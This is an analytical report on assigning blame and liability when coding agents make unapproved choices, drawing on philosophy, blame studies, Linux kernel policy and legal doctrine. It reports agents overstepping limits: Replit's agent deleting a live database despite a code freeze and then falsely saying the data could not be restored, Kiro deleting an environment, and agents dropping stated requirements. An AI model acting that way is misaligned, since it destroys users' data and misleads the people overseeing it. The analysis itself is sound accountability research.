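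Monperrus keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, regulated code, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. The last exception is broader than it looks, because it covers every choice that fills a gap in the instructions with something the delegator would have rejected. For example, the researcher required that her figure not depend on her laptop's chip, but that requirement wasn't in any file an agent could read.

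So the two sides are closer than the argument over line-by-line reading suggests, but they still have to settle who chooses which changes a person sees. If the reviewing agent chooses, it needs a good estimate of how likely the person is to object, and an agent that considers MPS ordinary will not report it. The researcher could avoid this by deciding in advance that any change that could affect a published number must be sent to her, even if the agent is certain about it.

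## Who deserves the blame, and whom people blame

Suppose the laboratory's investigation succeeds, and everyone there accepts that MPS lowered the accuracy, that the agent picked MPS and that the researcher never knew. They can still disagree about who is to blame, because blame also depends on what each party could have done, what they knew and what others had a right to expect of them.

### Four views of who is to blame

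The simplest view is that whoever puts a machine to work is responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias describes the traditional rule as holding a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for the consequences of its operation. The researcher chose to delegate, saved herself writing a script and put her name to the figure. The agent had authority to act only on her behalf, so on this view she is responsible whether or not she knew about MPS.

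This rule works well for accountability, since somebody always has to correct the paper, but badly for blame. Suppose one researcher repeats the training on three machines and another only glances at the output. If both publish a wrong figure, the rule treats them alike, although only the second was careless.

Matthias rejects the rule for machines that learn. He argues that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can be held morally responsible or liable for what such a machine does, because neither can predict it, even in principle. Unless society gives up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, it faces a "responsibility gap" that the usual ideas about responsibility can't bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises the argument as a claim that the less people can directly control or intervene in a technology's behaviour,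 the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

One reply is that people are often to blame for outcomes they couldn't predict in detail. Someone who lends a car to a reckless friend can be to blame for a crash without having known how it would happen. The researcher couldn't have predicted that the agent would write `mps` in her script, but she could have predicted that it would make choices she hadn't specified, since that is largely why people use agents.

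The example also fits Matthias's argument less well than it first seems. PyTorch's own tutorial code picks MPS on a recent Mac, so an expert could have guessed that the agent would too. The surprise was the faulty operation, which is ordinary library code and would have given the same wrong figure to someone who had never used an agent. Matthias's argument applies better when an agent drops a clear instruction for its own reasons.

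In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes the opposite mistake, blaming a human who had little control over an automated system. She studied well-known accidents, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, and their press coverage. The term compares the human to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary of her work by the ethnography organisation EPIC. EPIC adds that this can happen by accident or on purpose.

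With coding agents, the nearest humans are the researcher and the colleague who read the script. The university could truthfully say that a member of staff reviewed the code, but this would draw attention away from its failure to require a second training run, and from the design of a tool that reports an accuracy without naming the device. According to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, people often assume that a "human in the loop" can always overrule the machine, but shared control is more complicated in practice.

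This excuses the researcher only to the extent that she lacked control. An operator in a control room may have minutes to make sense of a failing system, while she had weeks before publication and could have asked at any time what the script ran on. A developer who switches on an automatic mode has also chosen to have less control. The label "crumple zone" is a good warning against blaming whoever is closest, but it doesn't establish how much control a person must have for blame to be fair.

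The remaining view is that blame should be shared according to each party's control, knowledge and role. The Path Model of Blame, a psychological model by Malle and others, describes ordinary judgement in similar terms. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned it into a ranking. A party that didn't contribute to the harm ranks lowest, at 0. One that contributed unintentionally gets 1, plus a point if it had an obligation to prevent the harm and another if it had the capacity to. A party that contributed intentionally gets 4.

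In the example, a PyTorch developer who received a convincing report of the fault and did nothing would rank at 3. A developer who had never heard of the fault might rank at 2, because they had a general duty to test the library but no realistic way to find this particular problem. The reviewing colleague's rank depends on whether the researcher asked them to check the method or only the prose. The main attraction of this view is that people can find out these facts.

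It also has a weakness that coding agents make worse. If blame depends partly on knowledge, everyone gets less blame for a choice nobody noticed. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, reviewed 33 philosophy papers on the ethics of AI agents and drew out their implications for software engineers. An agent that adds a feature also decides how long to keep user data, whether to write personal data to the logs and whether a new screen works with a screen reader. These look like implementation details, so a developer may approve the code without anyone having deliberately made these choices. Cheong and colleagues connect this with "ethical fading", the failure to notice that a decision has a moral side.

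Cheong and colleagues suggest that teams agree beforehand which types of choice an agent has to refer to a human, and record which agent and configuration produced each change and who approved it. This gives people a role before anything goes wrong, so they have less excuse for not knowing what the agent did. The suggestions are sensible, but no software team has tested them, as Cheong and colleagues point out. The papers they draw on mostly discuss other kinds of AI, such as negotiation chatbots and AI companions.

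Sharing responsibility can also let everyone blame somebody else, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. But having more culprits doesn't have to mean less blame for each, because the amounts needn't add up to a fixed total, as with Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility.

### Blaming the agent itself

None of these views blames the agent, but many people do, and philosophers disagree about whether that makes sense. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) summarises the dispute. Opponents argue that a machine lacks the moral understanding blame requires, and that without sentience it can't grasp what it means to harm someone. Supporters see blame as a social practice. They argue that people react to a wrongdoer first and consider its inner life later, if at all, and that the reaction can still be useful, for example by showing that the speaker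 takes a norm seriously.

The word "agent" adds some confusion. Cheong and colleagues note that software engineers use it as a technical term for software that acts on its own, while philosophers tie agency to intentions and mental states. "The agent chose MPS" is true in the engineers' sense, which this report uses, but that doesn't establish that the agent had any intentions.

Blame between people can lead to an apology, a change in behaviour or a warning to others. If the researcher tells the agent off, it will probably apologise, but her next session will start without any memory of this. Adding a line to the project's instruction file would do more good, as would complaining to the agent's maker, if that led to a version that names the device in its reports. She can do both without thinking of the agent as a wrongdoer.

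The best argument for blaming the agent is that when developers say publicly that it was wrong to hide the device, other users and the makers learn what people expect. But "the agent should have named the device" sets the same standard and leads naturally to asking who can make the agent do so, while "it was the agent's fault" tends to end the conversation. Cheong and colleagues object to the phrase "the agent decided" in incident reports because it names no accountable person, and Lima and colleagues mention the related fear that AI systems will be used to shield the people behind them.

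A coding agent can perform badly, and people should say so plainly. But on present evidence, blaming it would achieve little and create a real risk that the people who could prevent the next error will feel excused.

### Four versions of the same error

Changing the facts slightly makes the views easier to compare. In each version below, the agent trains through MPS and the published accuracy is three points too low. It helps to imagine that a human research student had made the same choice.

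In one version, the instructions leave the backend open and the agent never mentions which one it used. Suppose the fault in MPS was already public and a search would have found it. A student who made the same choice and didn't name the device would deserve mild criticism for the omission, and probably nothing worse. The traditional rule blames the researcher, while Matthias would excuse her. On the crumple-zone view, it matters that nothing in the agent's report could have made her suspicious. If blame depends on control, knowledge and role, her background matters too. Someone who works on machine learning every day and has heard that backends can disagree should have repeated the run on the CPU before publishing. A biologist training her first classifier could hardly have known to do that. The agent's maker also deserves some criticism, because it could make the agent name the device in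 its reports for all users at once.

Suppose instead that the instructions required CUDA and the agent used MPS anyway. A student who ignored a clear instruction and kept quiet about it would be the obvious person to blame. With an agent, no person fills the student's role, which makes this the clearest case of a responsibility gap in the example. Under the traditional rule, the researcher would still be to blame, even though she delegated carefully.

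The maker is a better candidate for blame. Wang and Zhang's results indicate that agents fairly often reason their way to dropping a stated requirement, so the general risk is foreseeable even though the maker can't predict each departure. The researcher's position is weaker if her instruction was lost when Claude Code condensed a long conversation, because she could have put it in CLAUDE.md. But a tool that can lose an instruction without notifying anyone has a design problem, even if its manual advises users to put instructions in that file.

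In another version, the agent names MPS in its plan and the researcher accepts. Matthias's argument hardly applies here, because the agent has told her in advance what it will do. A supervisor who agreed to the same plan from a student would share the blame for it. The dispute is over how much her agreement should count. Cheong and colleagues insist that approving a change isn't the same as controlling it. If "MPS" was one word in a forty-line plan, her approval seems to set her up as a crumple zone, because it ties her to a decision she didn't understand. If the agent had explained what could go wrong, she took a known risk, and it is fair to blame her for publishing without a check.

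Finally, suppose that MPS was a reasonable choice and the library had a defect that nobody knew about. Then neither the student nor anyone else is to blame, unless ordinary testing should have caught the defect before release. Only under a very strict reading of the traditional rule would anyone be blamed for this kind of bad luck, and the agent's involvement doesn't change that.

All the views hold that the researcher must correct the paper, and they mostly agree about the unknown defect. They disagree about whether the maker takes on the blame a student would have carried for the ignored instruction, or nobody does. They also disagree about the accepted plan, but partly over what the agent told the researcher before she agreed, which the session log would show.

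### What people said about blaming algorithms in 2023

How people actually assign blame is a separate question. Researchers usually study it with vignettes, short invented stories whose characters the participants then rate.

Lima and colleagues ran three such studies with 1,153 people in the United States, before coding agents were in wide use. In one story, a company's AI system rejected a job applicant. In others, a hospital's system decided that an emergency patient wasn't urgent. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and its user deserved, and explained their ratings.

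In one study, participants were no more inclined to blame the humans when a system explained its decisions. They did blame the developer and the user more when the explanation was discriminatory, for example when the system gave the applicant's gender as its reason. This effect was largest for the developer and close to zero for the system itself. When a patient died, blame rose most for the hospital.

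Participants' attitudes to blaming machines at all best predicted how much they blamed the system. Those who stressed the machine's role in the decision rated its blame 1.8 points higher, with the other factors held constant. Those who rejected the idea of blaming a machine, with comments such as "blame cannot be assigned to software", rated it 1.4 points lower, and those who pointed to its programming rated it 1.0 points lower. A statistical model with these attitudes and the details of the story explained about 44% of the variation in blame for the system, compared with about 3% without the attitudes.

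Participants explained their ratings after giving them, so some may have chosen a principle to justify their rating. Still, those who stressed the machine's role blamed the developer slightly more, by 0.3 points, which casts doubt on the fear that blaming a machine reduces the blame placed on its developer.

### When the AI chooses the means

Someone had set up the systems in those stories to make one kind of decision. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested something closer to delegation, running five experiments with about 690 people from the UK and the US. In the basic story, a man called Henry Brown asks a general-purpose AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides to hack hundreds of bank accounts.

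Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the loss and how much blame it deserved. In the first experiment, 50 people gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and gave Brown 45. The second experiment varied who had chosen what, with just over 50 people in each condition. The third had about 80 people in each condition and swapped the roles, so the AI gave the order and the human carried it out.

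| Story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human orders the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |
| AI orders a human to hack the bank | 87 | 57 | 0.73 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 94 | 25 | 1.80 |

The effect size is the average gap between a participant's two ratings, divided by how much that gap varied from person to person. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

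The second row is the closest to an open choice, because the human sets the goal and the AI picks the means. In that case people put more blame on the AI. Letting it choose the goal as well made almost no difference, so blame seems to depend on who picked the harmful step. However, Brown still scored about 50 for a vague but innocent request, so people will probably put some blame on a delegator even when the agent made the choice.

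People also judged the same act more harshly when a human did it. They rated a human who chose to hack the bank at 94 and an AI at 74. Earlier findings were mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite work in which people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, and a study of a farming decision in which people blamed a robot less than they blamed a human or a company.

The fourth experiment added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer knew from its own tests that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway. In the other, the AI chose to hack on its own, and the developer had skipped the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both. Ratings for the user were lower than in the second experiment, clearly so when the AI had chosen to hack. Ratings for the AI hardly changed. The new story also mentioned that the user had left the AI unsupervised, which should have raised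 his ratings.

In the fifth experiment, the AI had two parts, a language model that planned the attack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, participants gave the model a blame score of 70 and the tool 79. They gave the user 28, compared with 50 for the same request in the second experiment, where participants read about a single AI. Coding agents also have two parts, a model and a harness, so how much a team blames the delegator may depend on how much technical detail the incident report includes.

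Matthias argues that there is a responsibility gap because it would be unjustified to hold people responsible for a machine they can't predict. Carro and Lagnado think their results run counter to this, since participants still held humans responsible even when the AI played the leading part. But the fact that participants blamed humans can't show that the blame was justified.

There are good reasons not to apply these numbers to GPU backends. Hacking a bank is a crime, and participants often explained their ratings by what the AI had intended or foreseen, or by the norm it had broken. Training on the laptop's own GPU breaks no norm, so people might blame the agent far less for it. The wording may also have affected the ratings. Participants read that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", which strongly encourages treating it as a wrongdoer. Cheong and colleagues propose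 a vignette experiment to test whether such language shifts perceived responsibility away from vendors and deployers.

### When the AI is no longer an option

Somebody who blames the agent may then have to name a person or a company instead. In a November 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues examined whom people blame in that situation. They recruited 199 people in the United States, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to act as jurors. Each judged two of four stories in which an AI system had played a part in an accidental harm.

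One story in these experiments comes closest to an unapproved technical choice. A restaurant owner shares a web server with a neighbour who runs an electronics shop. He gives an AI agent the password and writes, "Fix my restaurant's website; it has been slow all week!" The agent finds the disk full, assumes that orders more than a week old no longer matter, and deletes them without asking. Most of the files belong to the shop, which loses $100,000. The neighbour had set up the server without labelling the files and had ignored two emails recommending backups.

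Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI and the AI. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks for both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. In the story about the deleted files, 37% of the answers gave the AI some fault. One participant gave it 65% of the fault because it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first".

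The researchers then told participants that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100% again among the other three. Three participants had started with the same division in a story about a leaked manuscript, and they did quite different things with the AI's 15%:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
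| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

A gave the AI's share to the company. B divided it among the company, the user and the victim in proportion to their existing shares, multiplying each by 100/85. C moved it to the victim and the user, and also reduced the company's original share.

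Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame ends up with the victim or the user. If the company should have taken all of that share, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had given the AI some fault (73%). If the other parties' shares should instead have stayed in proportion, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that people actively move blame away from the company, because the higher one includes B, who never changed their view of who was worse than whom. Even 27% is a lot, and this leakage is a form of Elish's crumple zone that nobody has to plan.

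The study also gives some support to sharing blame by control and role, at least as a description of what people do. Participants first said which parties contributed to the harm and which had the obligation and the capacity to prevent it. Among parties that contributed by accident, the one ranked higher on these answers got at least as much fault as the other in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% when the shares were shuffled at random. The ranking was much worse at predicting amounts, since two parties with identical profiles got shares within ten points of each other in only 37% of pairs, against 27% by chance. So people seem to agree more about which party is more at fault than about how much fault each deserves. However, participants answered the questions about obligation and capacity just before dividing the fault, which may have encouraged them to think in those terms.

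Participants who thought the AI systems they use had more ability to plan, or more capacity to feel, assigned only slightly more fault to the AI in the stories, and the difference could be due to chance. This fits Lima and colleagues' finding fairly well. People's willingness to blame a machine seems to depend on whether they accept the idea of blaming machines, which they can do without thinking the machine has feelings.

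### From the vignettes to a laboratory

All of these participants were strangers to the people in the stories, and they read a short account in which the facts were certain. A software team has to argue about the facts first. Its members also have to keep working together, some of them can affect each other's careers, and the person writing the incident report may be one of those at fault. Team members also know more about the tools, and an experienced programmer may think that a delegator should obviously have checked the device. The effects could be weaker, stronger or even reversed in a team.

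Better experiments would still not settle who deserves the blame, as the second question in the mock-juror study shows. The shop owner had failed to back up his files, and that failure was no worse after participants learned that an AI can't bear fault. If some of them then thought worse of him relative to the company, it was because they had to place the AI's share of the blame elsewhere. A laboratory that decides the agent can't be blamed could make the same mistake, so it should ask what the researcher did wrong before deciding that the remaining blame is hers.

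## Rules and disputes in software projects and companies

People who rate blame in a short story have no agreed rule to apply, but a software team can settle on one before anything goes wrong. The common rule is that whoever submits or merges code answers for it, no matter who or what wrote it. (Merging a change means adding it to the project's main version.)

### Signing for code in the Linux kernel

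The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have written down this rule and argued about it in public. A contributor sends a proposed change, called a patch, to a mailing list. By including a "Signed-off-by" line with their name, the contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The maintainers, who each look after part of the kernel, add their own sign-off lines as they pass the patch on.

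The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars agents from adding the Signed-off-by line to a patch, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that its licence is compatible and take "full responsibility for the contribution". *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) traces the policy to a 2025 meeting where maintainers treated human accountability as non-negotiable and did not welcome purely machine-generated patches.

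Under the same document, an agent looking for bugs must try to reproduce the bug, test its fix, and never send anything itself. It must also state explicitly what it could not build or test. A rule like that might have helped the researcher more than a signature, because it could have led her agent to report that it had not checked the accuracy on a second device.

### A disclosure tag that few people used

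Until recently, the kernel also required an "Assisted-by" tag on patches written with AI help. The rule published for Linux 7.0 in early 2026 asked for the agent's name and the model's version. Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled on the mailing list that the tag was meant to let developers find commits made with a model's help if a court ruled against that model over copyright, or if it turned out to tend to introduce a certain kind of security flaw. He wouldn't guess whether the tag would ever prove useful for either purpose.

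In July, some developers complained that the tag gave AI companies free advertising, and Corbet posted a patch shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM". At least one maintainer was already removing the tags before accepting patches. In October, attendees at the annual Maintainers Summit agreed to drop the requirement, and the current documentation no longer contains it.

The main problem was that few contributors complied. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of 18,533 changes (about 10%) carried the tag over most of one development cycle. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors use language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet because they feared a backlash.

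Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, wanted another disclosure requirement in its place. He argued that a rule tells people what the project expects, even if some ignore it. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, replied sarcastically that Pinchart should give up compilers and write in assembler to prove that he understood his code. His serious point was that he expects people "to understand what they are doing", whatever tools they use.

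The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* still asks contributors which tools and prompts they used, how they tested the patch and which parts of it the tools affected. Pinchart (2026) had pointed to these guidelines in July, and Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* reports that the October proposal left them unchanged. The Summit suggested putting such details in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. A cover letter has room for a fuller account than a tag, but Git doesn't normally store it with each commit, so someone tracing a faulty line would have to find the original message in the mailing-list archive.

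LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that when serious defects appear, nobody will easily be able to tell whether a language model introduced them. This is a small loss, because tags disclosing a model's use were already weak evidence. One developer had proposed a more informative tag that listed what the model did, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". The word "design" would at least show an investigator that the model had a part in decisions as well as in writing code.

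### Projects with other rules

In October 2025, the Fedora Project, which makes a widely used version of Linux, approved a policy similar to the kernel's. Contributors may use AI but remain accountable for everything they submit, and they must disclose substantial AI help. Reviewers may also use AI, but the AI may not make the final decision to accept a change.

Other projects ban AI-generated code. The Russian-language report *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026) names two: NetBSD, an operating system that has had a ban since 2024, and COSMIC, a desktop environment made by the company System76. NetBSD's rule, which is mainly about copyright, presumes that AI-generated code is legally tainted and requires written approval from the project's leadership before anyone adds it.

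A ban on coding agents makes it easier to judge a contributor who secretly uses one, because they have broken a rule even if the code is good. But if the code fails, the project still has to find out whether the agent's choice, the contributor's testing or a faulty library caused the failure.

### What the signature leaves open

Suppose the researcher submits her training script to an open-source project under her own name, and a maintainer merges it. If someone later discovers that the accuracy is wrong, the rule makes her responsible for dealing with it. She can't pass the complaint to the agent or refuse to help on the grounds that she didn't write the line that selects MPS.

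In practice, the duty may pass to the maintainer. Nearly 800 people contributed to the kernel for the first time in the cycle that Linux Stans describes, and some first-time contributors never return. If the researcher who promised to take responsibility for the script stops answering, the maintainer has to repair or remove it.

The rule doesn't establish that either of them was at fault. The researcher could have read and understood every line of a short script without knowing that one MPS operation returned wrong numbers. Torvalds's standard applies to people who submit code they can't explain, but it doesn't specify how far a submitter should investigate the libraries the code uses.

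Torvalds recently used language models to make sense of a bug report about kernel code that he found too obscure to follow. A separate test program then confirmed the bug and found three more, all dating from 2013. The tests gave him evidence that didn't depend on how well he or the model had understood the code. A signature would be more informative with a note of such tests.

### How four practitioners keep ownership

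Some experienced programmers have described how they apply this principle. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) analysed what four early users of coding agents published in 2025. They sorted each paragraph by the action or responsibility it described, then grouped the results into nine categories.

The four were Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger, Mitchell Hashimoto and Simon Willison. All of them let agents do much of the implementation but kept decisions about architecture and the technology stack for themselves. An agent could suggest alternatives but had no authority to decide. All four also held themselves fully accountable for the outcome, for somewhat different reasons:

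- Ronacher holds that ownership stays with the human even when an AI wrote the code.
- Willison thinks that owning code means delivering code that he has shown to work.
- Hashimoto exercises ownership through a final judgement before he ships the code.
- Steinberger looks after the overall architecture and checks selected parts.

Of these principles, Willison's is the most likely to expose the fault in the researcher's case, provided that "shown to work" includes comparing the accuracy on another device. Hashimoto's final judgement could miss it, because the script and the figure both looked plausible. Steinberger's approach would help only if he counted the hardware as part of the architecture. Ronacher's principle establishes who must answer for the error, but not what that person should check.

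Ververs and colleagues also describe the division of work with a RACI matrix, a planning table that shows who does a task ("responsible"), who must answer for it ("accountable"), and whom the team consults or informs. An agent can do a task, and a developer can consult it, but in this scheme it can never be accountable. The matrix is useful because it lets a team assign a task to an agent and still name a person who is accountable for it.

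The four practitioners are skilled programmers whom the researchers chose partly for their reputations, and they were describing how they meant to work. Their posts therefore can't show how often an agent chose part of the technology stack without their noticing. To address this, the researchers ran a survey in August and September 2026. They kept 242 of 413 responses after removing people who had skipped too many questions, given identical answers throughout or failed an attention check.

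Respondents overwhelmingly agreed that developers need to be held accountable for an agent's mistakes. Users of coding agents overwhelmingly agreed that mistakes in agent-written code can come from the agent, a human or both. These answers are compatible because developers can be accountable for a mistake without being at fault. Non-users disagreed slightly more about where mistakes come from. The researchers attributed this to naivety, although they can't establish the cause from their data.

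The division of work had shifted since 2025. Agent users now shared with the agent two tasks that the four practitioners had kept to themselves, one related to managing its context and the other to planning. An agent that helps write the plan also helps decide which choices appear in it. The researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn and their own contacts, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany, so we can't generalize the results to all developers.

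### "The model did that"

In *Your LLM Is Not a Colleague*, the programmer Danjou defends individual ownership more bluntly. He accepts "Claude and I dug into this" as an ordinary way to talk about tools, but objects to "my LLM did that" when something breaks, because it shifts the blame to something that can't take it. Nobody says "me and my calculator got the wrong answer", but the excuse works with an agent because it does seem to make decisions.

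Danjou partly blames marketing that presents agents as colleagues. He quotes the investor Jason Lemkin, who advised that customers should come to call an AI agent by a human name and miss it like a teammate. Danjou thinks that once a tool has a name and a place in the team, people can assign responsibility to it.

He also thinks the excuse harms programmers who use it, because they are admitting to colleagues that they shipped something they didn't understand. It ends the discussion too, since a reviewer can ask a programmer about their reasoning but can't question an author who wasn't there. He recommends saying "I didn't read this closely enough" instead, because it identifies something the team can improve, such as its tests, review process or prompt.

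That is good advice for someone who had time to read the code, but agents have turned many programmers into reviewers of more code than they can check, as most developers in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed. Danjou expects to merge around 650 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) this year, or two or three every working day. He doesn't object to running twenty agents in parallel and letting them review each other's work. He writes that the commit has the programmer's name on it "and that was always the deal", but when programmers wrote most of what they signed, they had thought about each line at least once.

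If an employer sets a pace too fast for careful reading, "I didn't read this closely enough" will be true every week, and the person with the least control over the pace will be the one who apologizes. Danjou's list of things to improve leaves out the workload and the design of the tool, which a fairer report would include.

Such a report should still record what the agent did. The next investigator needs to know that the agent selected MPS, and needs the agent's version and the session log. Recording the agent's choice becomes an excuse only if the report leaves out the researcher's part. The researcher could add, "I published the figure without repeating the run on the CPU, and our laboratory didn't require me to."

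### Replit's deleted database

The best-known public disputes about coding agents concern destructive actions rather than design choices like MPS. The damage was obvious, and nobody could defend the actions as reasonable defaults.

In July 2025, Lemkin was building an application on Replit, an online service whose agent writes and runs programs. According to his posts at the time and reports in Fortune and other outlets, he had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

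Lemkin blamed the agent for ignoring his instructions and Replit for giving users no way to enforce a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion "unacceptable", wrote that it should never have been possible, and did not blame Lemkin. Replit began separating the agents' development databases from the live ones and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing their code.

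The agent had violated a clear instruction, so this case resembles the version of the example in which the researcher asked for CUDA. Masad's response was sensible because the separation keeps the agent from reaching the database and deleting it, even if the agent misreads or forgets the word "freeze".

### Amazon's Kiro outage

The dispute over Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was less straightforward. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Kiro had been involved in a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, the previous December. Engineers had allowed the agent to change a system, and it had decided to delete the environment and recreate it. The public accounts don't quote the engineers' instruction, so outsiders can't tell whether the agent contradicted it or made a choice the instruction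 left open.

An AWS employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent act without intervening and that the result was foreseeable. Amazon blamed user error rather than AI. An engineer's role had broader permissions than intended, and Amazon argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It added that the interruption affected only the service customers use to examine their costs, and only in one region. Amazon then introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

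Amazon was right that narrower permissions would have prevented the outage. But an agent that repaired the environment instead of deleting it would also have prevented the outage, so the permissions don't rule out the agent as a cause. Amazon sells Kiro, so it had an interest in protecting the product by calling the outage "user error". The user was Amazon's own engineer, though, and Amazon had to answer to its customers whether the engineer or the agent was at fault.

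For ordinary customers, the maker and the employer are different companies, and each can blame the other or the user. Marcus's *Dario Amodei, hype, AI safety, and the explosion of vibe-coded AI disasters* discusses another user, who lost data while working with a coding agent and had no separate offsite backup. Marcus says that blaming such users is "half" right. Experienced programmers know that they need backups, but AI companies have encouraged people without that experience to build software. The user had also relied on the tool's built-in instructions and safeguards, and later concluded that the instructions were only "advisory". He should have kept a backup, but the maker can still be criticized if it led him to expect that the safeguards would work.

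### Reviewing an incident without looking for culprits

Many software companies try to avoid this kind of argument through blameless incident review. The engineer John Allspaw described the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in 2012, and Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) made it widely known. After a failure, the people involved explain what they did, saw and assumed, without fear of punishment for an honest account. The team assumes they acted reasonably given what they knew, then looks for the conditions that let a reasonable action cause harm. The review ends with a list of changes, each assigned to a person.

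In the Kiro case, such a review would examine how the engineer came to have too many permissions, why nobody had noticed, and why the agent could delete an environment without a second person's approval.

Blameless postmortems promise people no punishment so that they will be honest, but that promise makes no difference to an agent that has nothing to fear. To learn what the agent did, the team should rely on the session log and repeated runs rather than on the agent's own account. Assuming good intentions doesn't help either, because the team needs to know how the agent behaves under given conditions, whatever its intentions.

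A person who has deleted a database will probably remember it for the rest of their career, but an agent forgets it by its next session, so the agent's promise to be more careful is worth little. Blameless reviews still suit agents well, because a good one doesn't rely on promises, even from people. It favors changes that work when somebody forgets, such as separate databases or a second approval.

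Somebody must still act after a blameless review. If the team calls every cause a "condition", a careless employer or maker of the agent can escape criticism along with the frightened engineer whom the practice is supposed to protect. The team also needs to judge some conduct separately, such as knowingly hiding a warning.

The laboratory would need a different remedy from Replit's or Amazon's. Permissions can keep an agent away from a live database, but the researcher would have permitted training on a laptop's GPU, which is an ordinary action. A script that stops before producing a figure for publication unless it has a matching result from a second device would be more useful, and the laboratory can write it itself. The laboratory can't make the agent name the device in every user's report, so someone there should also be responsible for reporting the incident to the agent's maker.

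## Legal liability for an agent's technical choice

A software team can decide who repairs a mistake, but if the mistake loses somebody money, a court may have to decide who pays. The court looks at contracts and legal duties before it asks who picked the backend. The original example involved no financial loss, so suppose a company paid the university $40,000 to test the classifier, and both are in California. The low accuracy misled the company, which cancelled a product that would have earned it $500,000. The company can claim against the university, which can then try to recover the money from the agent's maker.

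It is unclear whether any court has ruled on a coding agent's design choice. The answers below therefore apply general law to the example, and they vary by jurisdiction.

### When the contract doesn't mention the backend

If the contract required training through CUDA and the agent used MPS, the university broke the contract. In California and England, a supplier that breaks such an express promise is usually liable even if it took every care, so proving that the agent had ignored a clear instruction wouldn't help the university. The company would still have to show that the breach caused its loss. The same applies to a promise about the result. If the university had promised a figure correct to within one percentage point, an error of three points would be a breach whichever backend the agent used.

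The company's contract mentions neither the hardware nor a margin of error, so a court can apply an implied term, a promise that the law adds to a contract. For goods, section 2315 of California's Commercial Code adds a promise that they will be fit for the buyer's particular purpose, if the seller has reason to know that purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement. Suppose the company had told the university that it would use the figure to decide whether to launch the product. If section 2315 applied, a figure three points too low would probably break the promise, even if nobody could have discovered the fault in MPS.

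A test is a service, though, and the law usually sets a lower standard for services than for goods. In *Gagne v. Bertran* (1954), a soil tester had badly understated the depth of loose fill under a building site, and California's Supreme Court held that people who hire such an expert can expect reasonable care and competence, but not infallibility. In England, the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 adds a similar promise of reasonable care and skill to service contracts. Custom software is harder to classify because the client buys both a program and the work of writing it. American courts often ask which of the two was the main purpose of the contract.

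Under the standard of reasonable care, the two sides would argue about what a competent laboratory does before it sends a client an accuracy figure. The company could point to public reports of faults in MPS and to how little work it would have taken to train again on the CPU. The university could reply that many laboratories train on one device and that nobody had reported this particular fault. The company's argument is stronger if the university knew that a $500,000 decision depended on the figure, because those stakes easily justify a few hours of checking.

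The university could hardly defend itself by saying the researcher didn't know which backend the agent had used, because a client can reasonably expect a laboratory that sells test results to know what it ran the test on. The claim wouldn't depend on whether she had approved MPS either, since that is internal to the university. It would be different if the company itself had agreed to MPS after learning the risks.

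Even if the company proves a breach, it may not get the full $500,000. In California and England, it can recover lost profits only if the two sides could have foreseen that kind of loss when they made the contract. It also has to prove what the product would have earned, which is difficult for a product that nobody has sold.

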